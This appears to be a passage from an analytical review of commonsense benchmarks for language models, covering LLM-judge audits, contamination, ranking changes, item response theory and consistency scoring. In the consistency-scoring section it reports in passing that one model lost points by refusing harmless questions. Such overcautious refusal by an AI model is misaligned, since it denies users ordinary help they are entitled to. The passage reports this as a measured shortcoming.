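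The audit results fit how the benchmarks were made. PIQA's writers changed only a word or two to turn a right solution into a wrong one, and its options rarely differ in length or give a logical clue to the answer. Many of Social IQa's distractors came from other questions, and nearly half of its items have mismatched grammar.

In education, a question that breaks two or more rules counts as unacceptable. By that standard, the judges rejected 25% of the SAT questions, 43% of ARC, 44% of AQuA and 64% of MMLU. They rejected 93% of PIQA, 95% of Social IQa, 96% of CommonsenseQA and all of HellaSwag. Balepur and colleagues take this as evidence that educators' methods are valuable. But exams also differ from the commonsense benchmarks in subject and format, and the rules were made for the exam format, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from who wrote the questions.

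The judges found between 17% and 45% of exam questions on the web, often on flashcard and tutoring sites, compared with at most 6% for the four commonsense sets in the table. HellaSwag's figure rounds to zero, but this can't be a good measure of what models have read, because two thirds of HellaSwag's questions come from WikiHow and the correct answer is the article's own next passage. A model trained on WikiHow may therefore have read the stem and the answer together. BenchMarker is designed to ignore pages that contain the knowledge without the question itself, and its precision and F1 imply that it found only about 56% of the copies that people found by searching.

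### Whether exam rules suit sentence completion

Every HellaSwag item fails the first rule because its stem doesn't contain a question. The reader sees the start of a text and has to work out from the endings what to do, which usually breaks the second rule too. These two rules alone would make almost any sentence-completion item unacceptable, however good its endings were.

Without those two rules, HellaSwag would still break about six of the remaining 17 rules per item, so the format isn't the only cause. But other rules also suit stories badly. An exam question should leave out details that the student doesn't need, but a commonsense story often has to include a few. If Dana's stem mentioned only the dead battery, a reader would know at once which fact mattered. The need for extra details may explain why the judges found unnecessary text in 81% of the Social IQa items.

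The judges also didn't apply the rules consistently. One rule forbids options that complete an unfinished sentence. HellaSwag's caption questions, about a third of the set, typically have this form, yet the judges flagged only 1% of all HellaSwag items for it. They also called the wording unclear in 99% of HellaSwag items, which is unlikely to be right because people choose the keyed answer more than 95% of the time.

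Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that some rules don't apply everywhere, but they used all 19 and weighted them equally, so a list of numbers in the wrong order counts as much as a second correct answer. For a commonsense benchmark, it would be better to report the rules about a single best answer, plausible distractors and clues separately, and to leave out those about the form of the stem.

### Accuracy and rankings

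Balepur and colleagues tested ten models on the audited questions. On Social IQa, the models averaged 97% on questions that broke at most one writing rule and 79% on the rest. The averages were 89% and 77% on CommonsenseQA, and 93% and 90% on PIQA. Models averaged higher on the questions with fewer flaws in all eleven benchmarks that had both kinds. Every audited HellaSwag question broke at least two rules.

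Online copies had a less consistent effect. Across all twelve benchmarks combined, the models scored 81% on copied items and 76% on the others, but in eight of the twelve they did slightly worse on the copied items. Much of the overall difference comes from MMLU, where they scored 85% on copied items and 75% on the others. The overall difference is weak evidence that copying has inflated scores on commonsense sets, which have few detected copies.

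Removing items with online copies or shortcuts didn't change the order of the ten models. Removing those with two or more writing faults did:

| Model | All items | At most one writing fault | Random items, same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1st) | 95.8% (2nd) | 91.6% (1st) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.4% (2nd) | 93.7% (4th) | 90.8% (3rd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3rd) | 96.1% (1st) | 90.9% (2nd) |
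| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4th) | 95.3% (3rd) | 89.9% (4th) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook Claude in the random selection too, so the writing faults explain only part of the change. In a permutation test, the change was larger than expected by chance. It is still weak evidence about common sense, because CommonsenseQA, PIQA and Social IQa together supply only about 160 of the items with at most one fault, while ARC and MMLU supply more than 900.

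The results may also be circular, because some of the judges were among the models tested. A model that misreads an item may answer it wrongly and call it unclear, and deleting the item then raises that model's score. Gemini models served as judges for 12 of the 19 rules. Seven of those used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose to first place. Claude 4.5 Sonnet served as judge for three rules and fell to fourth. This may be a coincidence, and repeating the ranking with judges that aren't in it would be an easy way to check.

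### How well the judges agree with people

Balepur and colleagues assembled 8,042 human labels to test the judges. About half were existing labels for student exams. Graduate researchers with experience of multiple-choice tests supplied the rest, because earlier work found that crowdworkers disagree with experts on 25% of such judgements. A second researcher relabelled a sample and agreed with the first at least 84% of the time on each check.

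| Check | Best judge | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Accuracy of one constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online copies | GPT-5 with Google | 71% | 0.44 | 54% |
| Shortcuts | GPT-5 | 82% | 0.61 | 64% |
| Writing rules, research benchmarks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 0.53 | 74% |
| Writing rules, student exams | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 0.33 | 93% |

The last column gives the score for calling every item flawed or every item sound, whichever scores higher. On student exams, where people found few faults, calling every item sound would have been more accurate than using Gemini.

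Agreement also depends on the rule. Command R, an open-weight model that Balepur and colleagues recommend for people who can't use commercial models, had a kappa of 0.94 for spotting "none of the above", but 0.40 for implausible distractors and 0.26 for whether there is a single best answer. BenchMarker uses a stronger judge for the last two rules, which matter most for common sense, but they are still harder to check than the presence of a fixed phrase.

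A judge with errors like these can greatly overstate a rare fault. Suppose that 5% of items really have two good answers, and that a judge catches 80% of them but also flags 15% of the sound ones. It will flag

$$0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.15 \approx 18\%$$

of all items, and fewer than a quarter of those will be faulty. A model's flags are therefore a good way to choose which items people should read, but a poor estimate of how many items are bad. Balepur and colleagues likewise advise against using BenchMarker as the only check.

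Checking items with a model first saves a lot of money. BenchMarker costs about $0.02 an item with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.10 to $0.15 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Palta and colleagues spent about $4.20 an item on human ratings and votes. A project could run the model on every item, then pay people to rate the flagged items and a random sample of the others to find out what the model misses.

### Where the audits disagree

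The audits give very different totals for the same benchmark. Mousavi and colleagues faulted 29.5% of Social IQa, and BenchMarker rejected 95% of it. The gap is smaller if we compare similar faults. BenchMarker's judges found more than one good answer in 32% of Social IQa items, while raters in the 250-item study favored an answer other than the keyed one in 22.4%. The 29.5%, 32% and 22.4% figures measure different things, but they all suggest that roughly a quarter of the items need rechecking.

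For HellaSwag, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found several equally good endings in 21.1% of questions, and BenchMarker's judge for that rule, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found them in 18%. The two models seem to have flagged many of the same questions. The rate was only 4% when Balepur and colleagues ran BenchMarker on GoldenSwag, from which Chizhov and colleagues had removed every question that Claude flagged for this. The human scores suggest that two models can share a mistaken idea of what counts as a tie, but their flags clearly aren't random.

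| BenchMarker's result | HellaSwag | GoldenSwag |
|---|---|---|
| More than one best answer | 18% | 4% |
| Options differ in length | 52% | 43% |
| Grammatical inconsistency | 68% | 79% |
| Shortcuts | 31% | 34% |
| Average share of the 19 rules broken | 42% | 44% |
| Average accuracy of ten models | 78% | 84% |

GoldenSwag has a larger share of grammatically inconsistent items than HellaSwag, despite heavy filtering for grammar. Every one of these items was already in HellaSwag, since nobody rewrote any questions, although Balepur and colleagues write that GoldenSwag adds inconsistencies, perhaps because of its automated filtering. The two audits also used different criteria for grammar. Claude checked for errors and typos, whereas BenchMarker's rule requires the options to have parallel structures, so four grammatical endings can still break it.

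The change of source probably explains most of the rise. Endings to a caption question often continue the same unfinished sentence, so they have to take a similar form. WikiHow endings are free-standing text and can begin in any way. Removing nearly all the caption questions would therefore raise the rate even if the filters removed no consistent items within either source. Running BenchMarker separately on the two sources would test this.

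The BenchMarker study gives HellaSwag a shortcut rate of 14% in its overview of the twelve benchmarks but 31% in its later comparison with GoldenSwag. The overview uses a majority vote among models, while the later comparison seems to use only GPT-5. In the appendix, the rate for HellaSwag is 31% with GPT-5 alone, 21% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 12% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Similarly, the rate for MMLU is 9% in the overview, but 12% both in the later comparison and with GPT-5 alone. The 14% is the right figure for comparing HellaSwag with other benchmarks, and the 31% is useful only for comparison with GoldenSwag's 34%.

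By either figure, shortcuts are much rarer than correct answers without the stem. Given only the endings, the three models together found the correct one in 84% of HellaSwag items. Chizhov and colleagues would count all of those against the benchmark, but BenchMarker doesn't count a correct answer if the model also guessed the missing question. GoldenSwag's 34% shows that the strict approach didn't solve the problem either. Its filter removed questions that a set of models, most of them small, could answer without the stem, and GPT-5 evidently found other clues in the remaining ones.

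### How few items survive

A benchmark must have enough items left after cleaning to distinguish between models. The table gives the 95% margin of error for a model that scores 90%. The BenchMarker rows show the number of items with no online copy, no shortcut and at most one writing fault, out of samples of about 1,000. These numbers are calculated from rounded percentages.

| Cleaned set | Items left | Margin of error |
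|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 1,525 | ±1.5 points |
| Social IQa, cleaned by researchers | 1,378 | ±1.6 points |
| PIQA, by BenchMarker | About 60 | ±8 points |
| Social IQa, by BenchMarker | About 40 | ±9 points |
| CommonsenseQA, by BenchMarker | About 30 | ±11 points |
| HellaSwag, by BenchMarker | 0 | – |

The first two sets are large enough for most purposes, but not to confirm that a one-point lead is real. The BenchMarker subsets are far too small to rank good models, because with 40 items, one answer changes the score by 2.5 points. The remaining items are also unlikely to be typical. On the Social IQa items with at most one writing fault, the average model scores 97%, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement.

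Rewriting faulty items instead of deleting them would keep more of a benchmark, but models don't yet do it reliably by themselves. Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B items from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, along with a list of each item's faults. The share of items with two or more faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the models introduced a new fault into more than half of the items. The judges that found the original faults also graded the rewrites, so these figures are as uncertain as the audit's. A person who knows why an item failed can often fix it by adding one fact, such as the missing age in the question about Robin and Aubrey. The new version then needs ratings from people who haven't seen the old one.

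## Whether repaired benchmarks predict other abilities better

Removing questions that a careful reader would object to doesn't necessarily make a benchmark's scores more useful. A driving theory test can have clear questions and correct answers and still be a poor guide to who drives well. Researchers distinguish between construct validity, whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and criterion validity, whether its scores predict performance on other tasks that need the same ability. The audits of Social IQa and HellaSwag examined construct validity. Checking criterion validity requires testing the same models on other tasks.

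Gevers and Daelemans tested this in August 2026 on 23 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from six families: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Pythia and OPT. They ran each model on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA, a revised version of each, three control tests and eight other tasks. Two of the revised versions, GoldenSwag and the cleaned Social IQa, are the original benchmarks without the questions the audits found faulty. The other two, WinoWhat and PIQA-RUP, contain reworded versions of the original items.

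### Most revisions keep the ranking

Gevers and Daelemans used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the order in which two tests rank the models. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The last two columns below give each benchmark's average correlation with accuracy on the eight other tasks.

| Original | Revised version | Revision | Original | Revised |
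|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | WinoWhat | Rewording | 0.343 | 0.250 |
| HellaSwag | GoldenSwag | Deletion | 0.340 | 0.335 |
| Social IQa | Cleaned Social IQa | Deletion | 0.279 | 0.282 |
| PIQA | PIQA-RUP | Rewording | 0.379 | 0.373 |

All the revised versions except WinoWhat ranked the models much as the originals had and predicted the other tasks about as well. This is partly because a filtered test reuses questions from the original. The cleaned Social IQa, for example, keeps 70% of them. Faulty questions also tend to lower every model's score. In the Social IQa audit, the five models' scores spanned 29 points on the sound questions and 20 points on the deleted ones. The deleted questions had narrowed the gaps between models but changed the order of only the top two.

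All the averages are low. A model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on another task by about six places on average, compared with 7.7 if the 23 models were shuffled at random. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on another task shared about one model or fewer.

The clearest difference between an original benchmark and its revision favoured the original. WinoGrande's ranking of models correlated at 0.883 with the ranking on a false-belief task, in which a model has to keep track of what a character wrongly believes, while WinoWhat's correlated at only 0.351. Gevers and Daelemans had made WinoWhat with two colleagues, so they had no obvious reason to favour this result.

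### What WinoWhat changed

Testers usually score a WinoGrande item by filling the blank with each option and adding up the log-probabilities of the words after the blank. For "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because the _ is too large," they compare the probability of "is too large" after "trophy" with its probability after "suitcase". *WinoWhat* criticises this method because the result depends on how natural the rest of the sentence sounds, and only indirectly on which noun the model prefers.

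WinoWhat therefore moves the blank to the end, as in "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because of the large size of the _" (an invented example). The tester then compares the probabilities of "trophy" and "suitcase". Five language models drafted the new sentences, and the researchers picked the best drafts and corrected 433 of them by hand. They also dropped 82 of the 1,267 original items as faulty. Three annotators reviewed a sample of 100 new sentences and unanimously accepted 85. They checked only the grammar and the position of the blank, so we don't know whether people find the new sentences as easy as the old ones.

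All 18 models in the 2025 study scored lower on the reworded items. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and OPT 66B from 69% to 58%. Memorisation explains little of the drop. The researchers found only 22 of the original sentences in Llama 1's training data and none in Pythia's, but both families lost accuracy.

The change in scoring probably mattered more. The scored words now differ between the options, so a model may score "suitcase" higher just because it is the more common word. (Gevers and Daelemans say only that they used the length-normalised likelihood of the answer options, so they may not have scored WinoGrande in quite the usual way.) PIQA-RUP also rewords its items but keeps the original's ranking, which suggests that rewording alone doesn't change a ranking much.

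WinoWhat is also too hard for the weaker models. In 2025, the four Pythia models scored between 52% and 53%, and four OPT models scored between 53% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Nine of the 23 models in the later study come from these two families. If they again scored this close to chance, much of their order was random, and a ranking with that much randomness can't predict results on another task well. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence that WinoWhat's items are worse at measuring common sense.

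### Controlling for general ability

A commonsense score may predict performance on another task only because generally strong models do well on both. The three control tests were meant to measure that general strength: BLiMP (grammar), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), and questions on algebra, logic and college mathematics from MMLU-Redux.

Gevers and Daelemans first calculated partial correlations, which here compared only the parts of two scores that model size, model family and the control scores don't explain. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

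That doesn't show that commonsense benchmarks measure only general ability. With this many controls and only 23 models, a partial correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant even before the correction. Also, models in the same family differ mainly in size, so controlling for both family and size removes most of the differences that a benchmark could explain.

The researchers then tested prediction by fitting a regression to five families, using it to predict the scores of the sixth, and repeating this for each family. They measured success with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. The table shows whether predictions that used commonsense scores did better than guessing the average.

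| Task | Items | What the model has to work out | Better than guessing the average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | 192 | What a character wrongly believes | Yes |
| TRIP | 100 | How a series of actions changes physical things | Yes |
| Presupposition | 201 | What a sentence takes for granted | Yes, but less clearly |
| Implicature | 121 | What a speaker implies without saying it | On one of two measures |
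| Indirect Requests | 64 | Whether a remark is really a request | On one of two measures |
| TimeDial | 60 | Times and durations in a conversation | Yes, on the only measure used |
| SARC7 | 100 | The type of sarcasm | No |
| CEI | 31 | What a speaker means or feels | No |

Adding commonsense scores raised $R^2$ from −0.28 to 0.48 for accuracy on False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP. These gains are large, but the starting points are suspiciously low. An $R^2$ of −0.28 means that model size and the control scores predicted False Beliefs worse than a constant guess would. Small and old models probably score near chance on graduate science and college mathematics, so their control scores are a poor measure of their general ability. The commonsense benchmarks are easier, and may have improved the predictions only because they measure general ability better. Adding an easier control,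 such as a reading test, would help check this.

Gevers and Daelemans also tested whether benchmarks best predict tasks of their own kind, for example whether Social IQa predicts social tasks better than physical ones. Overall, benchmarks correlated less with tasks of their own kind than with other tasks. The four original benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.92, so they could hardly measure separate abilities in these models. A high Social IQa score is therefore poor evidence of social understanding in particular.

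Some of the eight tasks have too few items to be good criteria. A score of 50% on CEI's 31 items has a margin of error of about 18 points, so no benchmark could predict it well. Gevers and Daelemans scored everything by likelihood, so the results may not hold for models that write out their answers. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and only the Pythia and OPT families had no training to follow instructions, so differences between families may partly come from that training.

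### Finding bad items from models' answers

A benchmark's makers can also look for bad items without reading them, by using a table of which models got which items right. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, started from the common practice of reporting a model's average score. If the average captures everything about a model's ability, and its answers to different items are otherwise independent, the answers have to follow the Rasch model:

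$$P(x_{ij}=1) = \sigma(\theta_i - z_j)$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ gets item $j$ right, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $z_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Under this formula, a stronger model is more likely to get each item right. So no item should correlate negatively with the other items or with the total score, and any item that does needs checking.

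Suppose the answer key for Dana's item wrongly lists "Look up the address on her phone" as correct. Four of 40 strong models choose that answer, as do 16 of 40 weak models. The correlation between being a strong model and being marked right is then −0.35, whereas it would be positive for a sound item.

Truong and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks, including OpenbookQA, which tests science facts together with common sense. For each benchmark, reviewers read the 50 items that had the lowest average correlation with the others. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of these items were faulty. Reviewers would also have found some faults in a random sample. About 30% of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a mathematics test, were faulty, mostly because the automatic marker rejected correct answers in a different format, such as "$7.00" instead of "$7". Commonsense tests scored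 by likelihood don't have that problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* used a related method with 114 models and reports that 95% of the 200 items it ranked as most suspect likely had wrong answer keys.

The method works less well on items with two good answers. If strong models split evenly between asking a passer-by and finding a café, the item's correlation may be close to zero rather than negative. The method also can't detect a preference that all the models share. Acquaye and colleagues found that language models mostly chose American answers over Ghanaian ones, so the method could miss an item with a purely American key. Deleting every item with a low correlation would also make the test narrower, because a good question about an unusual subject may correlate weakly with the rest. Truong and colleagues recommend using answers from 60 to 80 models made by at least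 ten organisations. The study of predictive validity used 23 models from six families.

GSM8K also shows that cleaning a benchmark can change the ranking considerably when scores are close. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top after an earlier group of researchers revised the test. Gevers and Daelemans compared models of very different strength, whose order a few bad items can't easily change. Their finding that revisions mostly preserve the ranking may not hold for a few leading models that score within two points of one another.

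### Finding the most informative items

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), released in September by a research institute in Seattle, drops the assumption that a benchmark measures a single ability. It uses multidimensional item response theory, whose standard form is

$$P(x_{ij}=1) = \sigma(\mathbf{a}_j \cdot \boldsymbol{\theta}_i - b_j)$$

Each model now has several abilities, listed in $\boldsymbol{\theta}_i$. The weights in $\mathbf{a}_j$ measure how much item $j$ depends on each ability, and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty. The program estimates all of these from the pattern of right and wrong answers, with no information about what any benchmark is supposed to measure.

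Ai2 analyzed 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six testing reasoning and ten testing safety. It found two main abilities, which matched those groups fairly well. The most striking exception was BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes. Ai2 had classed it as a safety test, but scores on it correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety. A model may therefore score low on BBQ because it mixed up the people in the story rather than because it was prejudiced.

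The program can also pick out the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. Keeping only 10% of the questions gave nearly the same estimates of the models' abilities as the full set. When Ai2 hid some answers, the program predicted whether a model had got a question right with 79% accuracy, compared with 70% for a simpler method based on the model's average score. The plain average was slightly better, though, for ranking models by their expected performance on hidden questions.

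None of the four commonsense benchmarks was among the 16, so BenchMIRT hasn't shown whether Social IQa and PIQA measure different things. Running it on all four together would be a good test, but it may not work on one small test set. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted models with two and three abilities to 15 small benchmarks and generally got unstable estimates. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, also warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed these methods. The language models in BenchMIRT's data all came out by March 2025, and every current model may get right an item that separated those older ones.

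### Requiring the right answer every time

Unlike filtering, consistency scoring keeps the same test items, but it gives a model credit for a question only if the model answers correctly on every repeat, or on every version of the question. This can still separate models when nearly all of them score above 95% on a single try.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used this method in November 2026 on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. The questions form 136 families of four: an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same skill. Each model answered every question six times. If $c$ of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all right is

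$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

which is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score.

| Model | One try | Four tries at the same question | Four tries at all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
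| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on one try, but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. The stricter measure also widens the gaps between models. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on families. The margins of error grow too, but only about threefold, so the stricter score separates these two models more clearly. (Opus lost 4.4 of its points by refusing to answer harmless questions.)

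Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because the top models got at least one answer right in nearly every family. However, a model that always answers three versions correctly and always fails the fourth would also meet that standard. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have come close to this pattern. It practically never solved about 11 of the 544 questions and was almost perfectly consistent on the rest, so its lower family score reflects repeated mistakes on particular versions more than answers that vary between tries. Across all 18 models, each kind of failure accounted for roughly half of the shortfall.

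These results also don't show that people are more consistent than models. Four people answered each of the 136 original questions once, and 90.8% of their answers were right. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. If errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time, even with one try at each.

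The exam is a weak test of common sense in particular. Only four families are about commonsense and physical reasoning, 58% of the questions include an image, and errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary simple questions.

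Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, applied a similar rule to 100 commonsense questions in text. One asks whether to walk or drive a rental car back to an agency across the street. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, gave the right answer 80.3% of the time, but it was right every time on only 74.0% of the questions. Tang describes ten runs per question but also reports 300 responses for the 100 questions. The percentages fit three runs, and a model is more likely to be right every time in three runs than in ten.

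Variants help only if they test the same knowledge as the original. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HellaSwag-Pro*, made seven kinds of variant from 1,600 questions and tested 41 models. Rewording had little effect on accuracy, but on questions about what a person will *not* do, accuracy averaged 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The models may have overlooked the "not". If so, this variant measures how well they handle negation more than whether they know what usually happens next.

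A project that scores by likelihood has to use variants, because repeating a question to the same model gives the same probabilities each time. The variants need very reliable keys. If a share $e$ of keys is wrong and the errors are independent, a model that always chooses the best answer passes a family of four variants with probability $(1-e)^4$, which is 92% when 2% of keys are wrong. In the study that compared ratings with answer keys, neither the ratings nor the vote supported the key in about 7% of items. If those keys were all wrong, a perfect model would pass only 75% of families built from items with that error rate, and its consistency score would make it look unreliable.
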